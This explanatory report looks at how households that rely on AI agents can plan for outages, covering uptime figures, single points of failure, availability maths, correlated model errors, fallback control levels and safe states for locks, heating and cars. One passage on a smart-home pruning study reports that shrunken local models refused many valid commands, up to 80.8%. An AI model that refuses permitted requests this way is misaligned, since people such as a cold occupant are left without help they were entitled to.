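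With about five weeks' notice, a model's retirement need not interrupt anything, but it can if nobody reads the notice. A company that sells a household agent will normally change the model for its customers. Owners who built their own agent have to change it themselves, and may have forgotten which script uses which model.

A discontinued product is worse because its users may have nothing to switch to. Humane sold the AI Pin, a voice assistant worn on the chest, for $699. On February 18, 2025, Humane announced that the Pin would lose its connection to its servers on February 28. After that, the Pin could no longer make calls or answer questions, although it could still report its battery level.

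Humane gave its customers ten days' notice, but the smart-home company Insteon switched off its servers in April 2022 without telling anyone. Its customers found out when their apps and schedules stopped working. Their wall switches still worked, and some owners regained remote control by connecting the hardware to Home Assistant. A group of users bought the company and restarted the servers about two months later, but few discontinued products are rescued this way. In the meantime, the owners who did best had devices that could be controlled from inside the house.

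### What uptime figures leave out

Uptime is the share of time that a provider counts its service as working. On June 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported 98.82% for Claude's website and apps over the previous 90 days, or about 25 hours lost. By August 26, the figure had risen to 99.36%, or about 14 hours lost (Anthropic, 2026). ChatGPT's uptime was higher, at 99.64%, or roughly eight hours lost, according to Notebookcheck. OpenAI (2026) had reported 99.91% for December 2025 to March 2026.

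Claude's API, which other companies' software uses to connect to Claude, lost about 20 hours of service in the 90 days to late April. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) called that substandard for a business service.

The Fable 5 withdrawal shows how much these percentages can leave out. It lasted 18 days, all within the 90 days before August 26, but Anthropic counted only 14 hours as lost in that period, so its count can't include the withdrawal. An agent that could use only Fable 5 had about 80% availability over those 90 days.

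Other ways of counting give very different results. Pulsetic's *ChatGPT vs. Claude* counts the time when a provider's status page showed no open incident of any size, which was 73% for ChatGPT and 80% for Claude over one 90-day period. These figures are too low for most purposes, since a small fault affecting few people counts as much as a complete failure. Pingoru's *Claude.ai Outage History* (2026) found an open incident during 51% of the hours in June 2026 but only 8% in July, and the notice about Fable 5 may explain much of the difference.

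An average also doesn't show who lost service. OpenAI warns that its figures combine all subscription levels, models and types of error, so one customer's experience may differ. Counts of user complaints are imperfect too, because they rise with the number of users. Complaints about Claude went from almost none in early 2025 to 314,996 in the first quarter of 2026, when many more people were using it (ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*).

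A provider's status page may not show that its service is slow. Schenck (2026) found in *Google Home devices not listening to you today?* that on June 30, 2026, some Google Home devices took most of a minute to respond or did not respond at all, while none of Google's status pages showed a relevant problem. A minute's delay matters more to someone waiting outside in the rain for the front door to open than to someone asking for a weather forecast.

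Silent degradation, in which the agent keeps answering but its answers or actions have become wrong, is the hardest kind of failure to count. In August and early September 2025, three separate faults in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse. In the worst hour, one of them affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. Users complained for weeks before Anthropic found the causes, partly because its own tests had missed the problem. Almost every request still got an answer, so checking only whether Claude was responding would not have revealed the faults.

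### A two-hour plan in the third week

Suppose the example household plans to handle a two-hour outage by using the keys and wall controls and leaving everything else until the agent returns. This plan works well for a typical provider outage, and even for the 12-hour Google Home failure.

Suppose the agent disappears for 18 days. The plumber comes on the third day and finds the door locked. In the second week a bill falls due and the monthly order for breathing-machine supplies doesn't go out. Throughout, work messages that the agent would have answered pile up in the owner's inbox. None of these tasks was urgent on the first evening, so the two-hour plan left them out.

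A plan for an outage lasting weeks needs a replacement for the agent. This could be a second agent from another provider, or an adult with the right logins and a list of what is due in the coming month. Both take time to set up, and an owner whose passwords are stored only with the agent may be unable to arrange either after it stops working.

The household also can't tell on the first evening which kind of loss it has. Anthropic promised on June 12 to restore Fable 5 as soon as possible, and users who relied on that promise would have waited until July. It is safer to set each deadline by how soon a delay would cause harm. If the second adult has ten days of supplies left and delivery takes a week, someone has to phone the supplier by the third day, however soon the provider expects to restore service.

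The durations in this table come mostly from the cases above. Several are based on only one or two cases, so they are a rough guide.

| Cause | Typical duration | Warning | Who can restore service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power or internet failure at home | Minutes to a day | None, but obvious at once | The household, or the utility company |
| Failed payment | Minutes, once the owner notices | Usually an email | The owner |
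| Suspended account | A week to permanent | Little or none | The company that suspended it |
| Provider outage | One to 12 hours | None | The provider |
| Shared cloud failure | Three to 15 hours | None | The cloud company |
| Silent degradation | Weeks | None | The provider, after someone notices |
| Government order | 18 days in the one case so far | Hours | The government, then the provider |
| Retired model | Permanent | About five weeks | The agent's supplier or the owner, by changing models |
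| Discontinued product | Usually permanent | None to several weeks | Usually nobody |

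## Finding single points of failure and estimating lost hours

An owner who knows how long outages last still needs to know which functions would stop together. The owner can list the household's functions, trace what each one needs, mark the parts they share, set how long each function can be down before it causes harm, and rank the shared parts. For a house, this takes an afternoon and a sheet of paper. A short calculation can then estimate how many hours a year are lost to failures of each part, and whether a planned backup, such as a second AI model, would prevent much of that loss.

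### Mapping the example household

The list should name results that people need, not devices. "Get in through the front door" is a better entry than "smart lock", because a metal key also gets people in when the lock's electronics are dead. The agent's permissions page and the bank statements are good places to find entries. The list should cover a whole year, since some functions, such as renewing the car insurance, come up only once.

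For each function, the owner lists everything it currently depends on, then what each of those things depends on. Opening the front door through the agent, for example, requires the owner's phone, the agent, the home internet, the lock maker's cloud and charged batteries in the lock. The owner can stop tracing at anything the household can neither inspect nor change, such as the provider's data centre. The list should also include whatever people need to regain access after a problem, such as a login code or a password reset.

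A grid shows which parts the functions share. In this one, "yes" means the function stops without that part, and "to regain access" means people need the part only when a login fails.

| Function as the household runs it now | Agent and provider | Home internet | Owner's phone | Owner's email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the front door | Yes | Yes | Yes | To regain access |
| Change the heating | Yes | Yes | No | To regain access |
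| Close the water valve after a leak | Yes | Yes | No | To regain access |
| Unlock and start the car | No | No | Yes | To regain access |
| Pay bills | Yes | No | To regain access | To regain access |
| Order breathing-machine supplies | Yes | No | To regain access | To regain access |
| Answer work messages | Yes | No | To regain access | No |
| Sound the smoke alarm | No | No | No | No |

The agent column has the most entries, as expected. Six of the eight functions need the mailbox after a failed login, but an owner who looked only at everyday operation would miss this because the email column has no "yes".

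The owner should estimate the time to harm under bad conditions, such as a January night with the second adult alone or a burst pipe while everyone is out, then compare it with the time someone would need to get a fallback working today. The parts to fix first are those where harm would occur before the fallback was working.

| Lost part | Most urgent function lost | Time to harm | Time to get a fallback working today |
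|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and provider, or home internet | Closing the water valve while nobody is home | Minutes to hours | No fallback until someone comes home |
| Owner's phone | Getting indoors on a winter night | Hours | Several hours, if a locksmith has to come |
| Owner's email | Paying a bill after a login fails | Days to weeks | Days, or never if account recovery fails |

The agent and the home internet tie for first on the list because of a single automation. If the owner moves that automation into the valve's own controller, the most urgent function lost when either one fails is heating in a frost, which someone at home can restore at the wall control within minutes. The phone then tops the list, although the household probably never thought of it as part of the agent system.

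### Shared parts that are easy to miss

Suppose the owner loses the phone on a winter walk and can't open the car or the front door. The owner borrows a stranger's phone to reach the agent, but the login page sends a code to the lost phone. The mobile company can move the number to a new phone, but it may send its confirmation to the owner's email, which also asks for a code. When two accounts each need the other for recovery, an owner who has lost both can't get back into either. To find loops like this, which a grid doesn't show, the owner has to trace each recovery on paper from start to finish, assuming the phone is gone.

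A fallback can also fail along with the agent if its password-reset links go to an inbox that only the agent reads. The lock maker's app, for example, is no help during an agent outage if the owner has to reset the password and can't get to the link. The owner should therefore trace what every fallback depends on as carefully as what the function itself depends on.

Payment cards and people can be shared parts too. One card may pay for the agent, the phone contract and the password manager. If the bank replaces that card after fraud, all three payments can fail within a month. In the example household, the owner is the only person who can approve a purchase.

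An owner can't always see which infrastructure two AI services share. When ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had trouble on September 3, 2026, Grok's maker SpaceXAI confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "compute partners", according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Anthropic may have been one of those partners, since Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026) had reported in June that it was renting one of SpaceX's data centres. An owner who kept Grok as a backup for Claude could therefore have had both running in the same building. However, Anthropic blamed an unspecified infrastructure issue, OpenAI blamed a routing error, and Xinhua found no public confirmation of a common cause. Notebookcheck warned that outsiders can hardly ever tell which providers share infrastructure.

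### Shelby's framework for financial firms

British regulators already expect banks to draw this kind of map. Banks must identify their important services, set the longest disruption each can tolerate, and show that they can stay within that limit. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) argues that firms often leave AI out of this exercise. They check whether an AI system is fair, accurate and well documented, but not whether the service could continue without it.

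Shelby's framework first lists the AI components behind each service, then sorts them into four tiers based on their criticality (how badly a component's failure would damage the service) and substitutability (how easily the firm could carry on without it). A component is substitutable if another model or provider could replace it in reasonable time, degradable if the service could fall back to something simpler, such as a manual process, and irreducible if neither is possible.

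| Tier | Criticality and substitutability | What Shelby recommends | In the example household |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High; irreducible | Get assurances from the provider, plan an exit and work to create a substitute | The password manager, if only the agent can open it |
| 2 | High; degradable or substitutable | Rehearse the fallback | Heating, front door, bills |
| 3 | Low; irreducible | Contain it, and watch for it becoming critical | The agent's memory of what each relative likes |
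| 4 | Low; substitutable | Ordinary monitoring | Comparing broadband prices |

The framework's central claim is that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control", where a control is a measure that actually reduces a risk. In one of Shelby's examples, a bank replaces its rule-based payment monitoring with an AI model and scraps the old rules. The bank then has no fallback, even if its records list one, so the model belongs in Tier 1. In another, a customer-service assistant is in Tier 2 because human staff could take over the calls, but it moves towards Tier 1 if the bank cuts those staff to save money.

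The example household has made the same mistake with its front door. The fallback is a metal key, which would put the door in Tier 2, but the only copy hangs in the hallway, so the door is in Tier 1 for anyone locked outside. A household fallback has the resources it needs when the object is within reach and working and someone present knows how to use it.

The banks' limit on disruption is close to time to harm. Shelby would extend it to cover how wrong a service may become, as well as how long it may be missing, to catch silent degradation. For example, the household could decide that the heating has failed if the living room stays below 16°C for two hours, whatever the agent reports. The last step is to add up everything that depends on one provider. Even if no single use is critical, losing mail, calendar, bills and the heating schedule at once is a bigger problem than the four separate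 entries show.

The framework fits a household badly in a few ways. Criticality is only high or low, so a failed breathing machine and an unpaid bill can both count as high, although the machine's failure could cause harm far sooner. Sorting by time to harm within each tier fixes this. A component's tier can also change with the weather or with who is at home.

Banks and households differ even more in their resources. A bank can demand assurances from a supplier and keep trained staff on shift, whereas a household has a standard subscription and two adults, one of whom may be ill. For Tier 1 functions, the household can therefore only create a substitute or give the function up. Shelby also concedes that a firm can hardly monitor a model's drift when it uses the model through someone else's interface, as nearly every household does. The framework's examples are invented, so it has so far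 been useful only for the questions it prompts people to ask.

### Lost hours in a chain of parts

Availability is the share of time that something works. When the agent changes the heating, the model, the home internet, the heat-pump maker's cloud and the account login all have to work at once. Engineers say that such parts are in series. If they fail independently, the availability of the whole chain is the product of the parts:

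0.995 × 0.997 × 0.998 × 0.9995 = 0.9895

A year has 8,760 hours, so a chain that works 98.95% of the time loses about 92 of them.

| Part | Illustrative availability | Lost hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 99.5% | 43.8 |
| Home internet | 99.7% | 26.3 |
| Device maker's cloud | 99.8% | 17.5 |
| Account login | 99.95% | 4.4 |
| Whole chain | 98.95% | About 92 |

For parts this reliable, adding the lost hours gives nearly the same answer as multiplying the availabilities. The sum is slightly higher because it counts the time when two parts are down together twice.

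Only the model's figure can be compared with a published one. Notebookcheck reported 99.5% uptime for Claude's API over the 90 days to early September 2026, and 99.94% for OpenAI's. Using OpenAI's figure would cut the time lost to model outages from 43.8 hours a year to about five, and would make the home internet the least reliable part. Owners should use figures for their own services before buying anything.

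### What a second model would save

Suppose the owner adds a second model, also available 99.5% of the time, and the agent switches to it whenever the first one fails. The model layer then stops only when both are down. If their failures are independent, the two unavailable shares multiply:

0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025

That is 0.2 hours a year, or about 13 minutes, instead of 43.8 hours.

This figure is too good, because it ignores common-cause failures. The beta-factor model is a simple correction that engineers use in safety analysis. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the study of such failures. The method divides each part's failures into two groups. A fraction β hits both parts at once, and the rest strike each part separately. If each part is unavailable for a share q of the time, the pair is unavailable for approximately:

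β × q + ((1 − β) × q)²

The first term covers common-cause failures, which a second copy can't protect against. The second covers unrelated failures that happen to overlap. With q at 0.005 and β at 10%, the result is 0.0005 + 0.00002, or about 4.6 lost hours a year. Nearly all of that comes from the first term, so a more reliable second model would barely change it.

As a rule of thumb, if a backup is well designed, about 1% to 10% of the main system's failures also disable the backup. This fraction is called β. For two AI models from different companies, β could easily be above 10%.

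| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Lost hours, model layer | Lost hours, whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2 | 48 |
| 1% | 0.7 | 49 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 53 |
| 50% | 22 | 70 |
| 100% (the second model never helps) | 43.8 | 92 |

Even with a perfect second model, the chain would lose 48 hours, because the internet, the device cloud and the login can still fail. At 10%, the second model saves about 39 hours a year, and a third could save at most another 4.6. A heating schedule stored in the heat pump does better than either, because it doesn't need a model, the internet, the device cloud or the login.

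The system also needs a switch that detects when the first model is down and changes over to the second. This switch is in series with everything else, so if it works 99.9% of the time, it adds nearly nine lost hours a year, about twice as many as the common-cause failures, and brings the chain's total to 61 hours.

### What a yearly average hides

Suppose one model goes down 22 times a year, for two hours each time. It loses 44 hours a year, so its average availability is 99.5%. Another model fails only once every ten years, but for 19 days, slightly longer than the Fable 5 withdrawal. It loses 456 hours over the decade, or 45.6 a year, so its average availability is also about 99.5%.

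The two-hour plan, with its keys and wall controls, would cover all 22 short outages in one model but not the 19-day loss in the other. The owner would also get no warning of that loss from published figures, because a 90-day uptime page would show 100% for most of the decade.

It is more useful to count only the time an outage lasts beyond each function's time to harm. For a bill with ten days to spare, the short outages count as zero and the long one counts as nine days. For a leak in an empty house, any outage at the wrong moment could be long enough to cause harm. The beta-factor formula can't distinguish short outages from long ones, because its q is an average. The owner should use it to compare purchases and plan separately for the longest loss that seems possible.

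### Whether outages at different providers coincide

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) is the best published study of this, but it is already old. It uses the official outage records of eight AI services up to August 2024. When one of Anthropic's services had an outage, each of the company's other services had one on the same day more than 80% of the time. OpenAI kept its services more separate, but its API still had an outage on about half of the days when ChatGPT did. The researchers found no correlation between outages at different providers and concluded that one company's service could back up another's.

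The overlap between the ChatGPT and Claude incidents on September 3, 2026 casts some doubt on that conclusion. It lasted 78 minutes by Notebookcheck's times. At the uptimes both companies reported for those 90 days, independent failures would have overlapped for about three minutes in the whole period. The comparison is rough because many requests still succeed during an incident, and one morning can't establish a value for β, but it suggests that a household shouldn't assume β is zero.

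### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A service that gives wrong answers still counts as working in availability figures. A second model that takes over during outages doesn't prevent wrong answers, so an owner might instead have several models answer each question and follow the majority, or have one model check another's answers. Both methods help only if the models make different mistakes.

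Different language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

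The pattern is similar when models write software. Engineers have long tried to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote, but Knight and Leveson found that the versions often failed on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested the same approach with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share that passed every test from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the gain possible with independent failures. Failures overlapped most on unusual inputs, where a household would most want a second opinion.

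Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, while Kim's group found the opposite. The task may explain the difference, since one study used programs and the other used multiple-choice questions. Choosing dissimilar models seems to help. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how differently 38 models produce their text. Groups selected for that difference settled on the same wrong answer less often than equally capable groups.

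*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the household's calculation, because it includes both a beta factor and a combining rule that can itself fail. Three models read official web pages and listed the hazard codes for nine chemicals, ten times per chemical. The best model made no mistakes in 90 runs, the middle one made seven in 87, and the weakest made 30 in 90. The majority vote was wrong once, so it protected the system against the two weaker models, but the best model alone did at least as well.

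The single wrong vote began when a server error removed one model's answer. The two remaining models had to agree, and one of them had missed a code. The team also calculated that a voting step that failed 5% of the time would lose most of its advantage over the middle model. Nine chemicals are too few to rank these models, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes. The advice to compare any group of models with the best single one, and to test the part that combines them, should still apply to a household.

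A checking agent has the same weakness as a voter. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. If the household's agent misreads "lock up and warm the car at seven" and leaves the door unlocked all night, a similar model checking the plan might make the same mistake. None of these experiments involved an agent running devices, so how often that would happen is unknown.

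### One agent or several

If separate agents manage the owner's house, money and job, the others can keep working when one fails or is hacked. The owner can also give each agent only the permissions it needs.

Much of this benefit disappears if the agents share a provider or a login. Three agents on one company's servers would go down together in most of the Anthropic outages that Chu's group recorded, and three that sign in through the same email account would all stop if the owner lost it. The household's grid would list these agents in three separate columns, even though they would nearly always fail together. Agents from different providers, each with its own login, are an improvement, but they cost more and give the household more to learn in an emergency.

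Several agents can also conflict with each other. An agent that saves money might turn the heat pump down at five o'clock, when electricity is expensive, and another that looks after comfort might turn it back up when the temperature drops to 18°C. Both are doing what the owner asked, but the heat pump may switch on and off all evening. Two agents might pay the same bill. One might lock the door at eleven when the other has told a guest to arrive at 11:30. Anyone investigating these problems would have to read both agents' histories.

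Some owners would argue, with good reason, that one well-kept agent is more reliable than a house full of neglected gadgets. Without an agent, a lock's battery can die or a sensor can lose its connection, and nobody finds out until they need it. To use invented but plausible numbers, suppose a house has 20 devices that each work 98% of the time because nobody maintains them. On average, 0.4 of them are out of action at any moment. Now suppose an agent runs all 20 and reports faults early, so that each device works 99.8% of the time and the agent itself is available 99.5% of the time. The average falls to 0.14, about a third as many.

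The neglected devices almost never all fail at once, but an agent failure disables all 20 together, for about 44 hours a year. A household can live with one dead device much more easily than with a house where nothing responds, so the agent's lower average downtime matters less than it seems to for any device whose failure can quickly cause harm.

The household can get most of both benefits if the agent maintains the devices but the devices can run without it. For example, the agent checks the lock's batteries, and the lock keeps its own schedule. One agent for everyday use is then enough for most homes. A second agent from another provider can serve as a spare, with a separate login and no control over any device until somebody gives it control.

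## Fallback modes for the home and the car

A second agent can replace the first only while the house has electricity and an internet connection and somebody can log in. So the household also needs simpler ways to run each function, including some that work in the dark with a dead phone.

### Five levels of control

A function can run at any of five levels, and each level needs less equipment than the one above it. For the heat pump, the levels look like this:

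| Level | Who or what controls the heating | What it needs | What the household gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | The provider's model, using the calendar, electricity prices and weather forecast | Electricity, internet, provider, login, maker's cloud | Nothing |
| Smaller local model | A model on a computer in the house that understands spoken requests | Electricity, home network, that computer | Long-term planning and some accuracy |
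| Fixed rules on a home hub | A stored schedule, such as 20°C from six in the morning | Electricity, home network, hub | Spoken requests, and a response to anything unusual |
| The device's own controls | The thermostat on the wall | Electricity | Coordination with other devices |
| Manual operation | A person who lights a stove or drains the pipes | Someone at home who knows how | All automation |

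Each household function can fall back separately and can skip levels. If the internet fails, the hub's schedule can take over the heating at once, while bill payments pause until the agent returns. If the electricity fails, the heating goes straight to manual operation.

The lowest fallback level for each function has to work without the internet, the agent or a phone, and act before harm occurs. The wall thermostat meets this requirement during an agent outage, because someone at home can reach it in minutes and a house takes hours to become dangerously cold. The stop tap meets it for a burst pipe only when someone is home to close it. In an empty house, the lowest level has to be a valve that closes by itself when its own sensor gets wet.

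Often the best fallback is to have the device itself run the function every day. An agent could load a week's heating plan into the thermostat every Sunday instead of sending a command for each temperature change. If the agent failed on Wednesday, the house would follow Sunday's plan for four more days and then return to the thermostat's default schedule. Unusual settings also need an end date. A thermostat set to hold 12°C until January 4 will warm the house in time for the household's return from holiday, even if the agent has failed.

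### Safe states for each device

These are reasonable safe states for the example household. Several involve a conflict between two kinds of safety.

| Device | Safe state without the agent | Reason | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-door lock | The inside handle always opens the door; from outside it stays locked, and a metal key opens it | People may have minutes to get out of a fire | Fire escape against burglary |
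| Heat pump | Its thermostat holds 18°C when anyone is home and 12°C when the house is empty | Cold harms people well before it freezes pipes | Health against cost |
| Water valve | Stays open until its own sensor detects a leak, then closes | A burst pipe can ruin a house in hours | Leak protection against fire sprinklers on the same pipe |
| Smoke alarms | Sense smoke, sound, and set each other off without the agent or the internet | The time to harm is minutes | Silencing false alarms against missing a real one |
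| Breathing machine | Continues at its prescribed settings, with its own buttons, alarm and a battery | Stopping may be dangerous | Battery life against comfort features such as a heated humidifier |
| Cameras | Outdoor cameras record to storage in the house; indoor cameras switch off | A missing picture rarely hurts anyone | Evidence of a burglary against privacy |

The lock is the hardest case. A burglar who breaks a pane beside the door can reach in and turn the inside handle, so some owners fit a lock that needs a key on both sides. In a fire, that lock can trap people who can't find the key. Stronger glass is better because it slows the burglar without hindering anyone's escape.

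Some owners also set the door to unlock when a smoke alarm sounds. This lets a neighbour or a fire crew in faster, though people inside don't need it if the handle always works. However, a false alarm in an empty house leaves the door unlocked. In the example household, the second adult might not be able to reach the door in time, so the hub could unlock it during an alarm, but only when somebody is at home. If the hub fails, the neighbour can use their metal key.

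The heat pump needs two fallback temperatures because a thermostat's frost setting, often between 5°C and 7°C, keeps the pipes from freezing but is too cold for people. The World Health Organization recommends at least 18°C indoors during cold seasons. Some heat pumps have outdoor water pipes, which can freeze during a power cut. Installers can fit these with a mechanical valve that opens when the water falls to about 3°C and drains it before it freezes. This protects the heat pump, but the house then has no heating until someone refills the system.

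The backup power a breathing machine needs depends on why the person uses it. People with sleep apnoea, whose breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, can often manage a night without their machine, though their clinic should confirm this. Someone who can't breathe unaided may have only minutes if the machine stops. Ventilators normally have a built-in battery, but most sleep-apnoea machines don't. A machine that draws 40 watts uses 320 watt-hours in eight hours, so a 500-watt-hour battery should cover one night, even with some loss in conversion. The agent can keep reading the nightly data, but it shouldn't be able to change the pressure or turn off the alarm.

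The agent shouldn't be able to silence the smoke alarms. If burnt toast sets one off, a person can press the button on it, which also means someone has gone to look.

### Keeping control inside the house

The two middle levels depend on devices that accept commands from within the house. Home Assistant, the open-source program that Bhutani connected to Claude, can store rules on a home server and send commands over the home network. However, it can reach some devices only through their maker's cloud. A heat pump connected this way stops responding to the home server when the internet fails. Home Assistant's documentation labels each type of connection as local or cloud, so an owner can check before buying a device.

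Matter, a smart-home standard supported by Apple, Google, Amazon and Samsung, lets one company's hub control another company's devices directly over the home network. It covers locks, thermostats, smoke alarms, water valves, heat pumps and, more recently, cameras. A device can accept commands from several hubs at once, so the household could connect the front-door lock to both Home Assistant and an Apple or Google hub. If one hub breaks, the other can still control the lock.

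A device with a Matter logo may still need the internet for some features. Its maker can offer basic commands through Matter and keep other features in an app that depends on the maker's cloud service. The standard also doesn't determine where an automation runs, so a phone app may store a Matter lock's schedule on a remote server. A new hub usually needs each device's setup code, which is often on a sticker on the back of the device, so the owner should keep copies with other household papers.

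Some functions need an outside connection however well the house is equipped. Without the internet, alerts can't reach someone at work, and the hub can't get tomorrow's electricity prices or weather forecast. Most commercial speakers also need a remote server to interpret speech, as the Google Home outage of August 2026 showed.

The hub can also fail, because it needs electricity, a working disk and usually the router. A small backup battery should power the hub and the router, and a separate drive should hold a copy of the hub's settings.

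### What a small local model can do

A model that runs in the house lets people keep making spoken requests during an internet outage. Home Assistant can work with local or cloud models. At four bits per parameter, a common level of compression, a model with 4 billion parameters takes up about 2 GB, which many ordinary computers can hold. Such a model can't plan a holiday as well as the agent can, but it can turn "make the bedroom a bit warmer" into a command for the right radiator.

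In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (September 2026), Zhang, Lange and colleagues at Amazon's Alexa division published the most detailed test yet of how this ability fails as models get smaller. They pruned four models from Alibaba's Qwen family, removing parts of each trained model to save memory, then trained each pruned model on about 50,000 smart-home examples to recover some of its ability. They tested the models on more than 19,500 requests and counted an answer as correct only if every action in it was right.

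Three of the four models were dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every word. Removing 10% of a dense model lowered accuracy by less than 0.6 percentage points in seven of eight combinations of model and method, but removing more made accuracy drop sharply. The fourth model was a mixture of experts, which has many small sub-networks and uses only a few for each word. Removing 70% of these sub-networks cut the model from 35 billion to about 12.5 billion parameters and changed its accuracy by only 0.37 points, which could easily be due to chance. At four bits per parameter, the smaller model would take up about 6 GB instead of about 17.5 GB, though the researchers didn't test four-bit compression.

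The pruned dense models lost accuracy on the details of a request faster than on its general idea. With half of the model removed, accuracy fell by an average of 24.2 points for choosing the device and 21.1 points for choosing the operation. It fell by 20.7 points for choosing a value, such as a temperature, but by only 14.5 points for choosing which setting to change. Such a model may therefore correctly identify a request to unlock a door but select the wrong door. Accuracy fell most on requests that were only partly possible, such as turning off a bedroom light and a balcony heater in a house that has no balcony heater. It dropped by about 10 points on these requests for every additional 10% of pruning.

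Heavy pruning also made models refuse more valid commands. The complete 4-billion-parameter model refused 7.7% of them. Removing half of the model raised that rate to 56.2% under one pruning method and 80.8% under another. The model pruned by the second method also refused 99.9% of impossible requests, so it would have scored nearly perfectly on a test of those requests alone. Refusing a request for mood lighting does no harm, but refusing the second adult's request for more heat on a freezing night could.

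A stable average can also hide changes in individual answers. As Zhang and colleagues pruned the mixture-of-experts model further, its average on one public test stayed nearly flat, but 14.1% of requests switched between right and wrong at some point. Even the unpruned model, when it chose its words with some randomness, gave both right and wrong answers over three runs to 24.1% of that test's requests involving several devices or actions. The household should therefore turn this randomness off in a fallback model and test it on the requests that matter most to them, instead of relying on a published average.

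All four models came from one family, and the study didn't measure speed. The retraining needed at least 32 data-centre processors, so a household would have to download a model that someone else had pruned and retrained.

A few limits would make a small model safer as a fallback. The hub can match common phrases, such as "heating to twenty", to fixed commands without using the model. For everything else, it can reject values outside a set range, such as a heating temperature below 12°C or above 24°C. The owner can also choose which devices the model can control, since a mistake with a door could leave the house open all night, which is more serious than switching on the wrong lamp. Automated Home's *Why giving AI total control over Home Assistant* recommends that only people operate locks and alarms. The article is a weak source, written partly with AI and citing unnamed experts, but for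 a small fallback model its advice fits the Amazon results.

### What standards and laws require

ETSI EN 303 645, the European standard for consumer devices that connect to the internet, recommends that devices keep working locally when they lose the network and recover cleanly after a power cut. It also recommends that they reconnect in an orderly way, because a million devices returning at once could overload the servers again. The standard uses "should" for these points, which makes them recommendations, although The Art of Service's *ETSI EN 303 645*, a compliance vendor's summary, uses "shall". When Britain turned parts of the standard into law, it included the rules on passwords, reports of security flaws and the length of support, but left out those on outages.

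The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding, and most of its obligations apply from December 11, 2027. It requires makers of connected products to protect the availability of "essential and basic functions", including after an incident. It treats the maker's own cloud as part of the product if the product needs that cloud to perform any of its functions. Smart locks, alarm systems, security cameras and home voice assistants face stricter checks before they go on sale.

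The act gives a household only limited protection. It doesn't list the essential functions, so a maker could decide that a lock's keypad is essential and its schedule isn't. Its subject is cybersecurity, so a company that closes its servers for business reasons, as Insteon did, might not breach this requirement. It also doesn't cover the household's breathing machine or car, because medical devices and cars have their own rules.

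The International Residential Code, a model building code that most US states use in some form, requires each home to have an exit door that people can open from inside without a key or any special knowledge or effort. If that door opened only through an app or a spoken command, it would not meet the code. Rules for private homes differ between countries, so the owner should check the local code before replacing a lock.

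A home car charger sold in Britain must still be able to charge a car after it loses its network connection. Most smart-home law has no requirement of this kind.

### Getting into the car and keeping it charged

A phone can open a car in two ways, and many owners don't know which they are using. A phone key communicates with the car directly over short-range radio, so it usually works in an underground car park with no signal. The unlock button in the carmaker's app may instead send a command through the company's servers and the car's mobile connection. When Tesla's app failed for several hours in November 2021, some owners who relied on it said they couldn't get into their cars.

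A card key has no battery and works when the driver touches it to the right spot on the car. Each adult in the household should carry one in a wallet. People often keep the card in their phone case, so if they lose the phone, they lose the card too. Some phones can still open a compatible car for a few hours after their batteries run down, but this doesn't help if the phone is stolen.

If the car's low-voltage battery dies, the phone and the card may both fail to unlock it, because many modern doors need electricity to open. Some cars have a metal key inside the key fob for this situation. In September 2025, US regulators opened an investigation into the Tesla Model Y after parents reported that the outside handles had stopped working with children in the car. From 2027, China will require new models to have mechanical door releases inside and out. Everyone who rides in the household's car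 should know where the inside releases are, since in some cars the rear ones are under a mat or behind a panel.

Charging needs a safe state too. The owner should store the charging schedule in the car, like the heater's timer, so that charging still starts if the agent goes down overnight. Even more simply, the car could start charging as soon as someone plugs it in, continue until it has enough range for an urgent trip, and then wait for the cheap hours. A typical 7-kilowatt home charger adds 35 to 40 km of range an hour, so charging to this minimum at the evening price costs little.

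If the car has not been preheated, the driver can scrape the ice off the windows. In severe cold, the household should allow more time and expect a shorter range.

### Safe stops and human takeovers

The household's agent schedules the car but doesn't drive it. If the car can drive itself, the carmaker's separate system drives it, and that system's fallback has to act within seconds.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which sets EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles, defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A car without a driver has to reach this state unaided, through a minimal risk manoeuvre such as slowing down and pulling onto the hard shoulder.

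Other automated cars rely on a fallback-ready driver, who may look away from the road but must take over when the system signals. Regulation 157 from UNECE, the UN body behind many countries' vehicle rules, covers systems of this kind that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on motorway-like roads. When the system reaches its limits, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take control. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre. In most situations, the driver gets at least ten seconds before that manoeuvre begins. A car at 130 km/h covers about 360 metres in that time.

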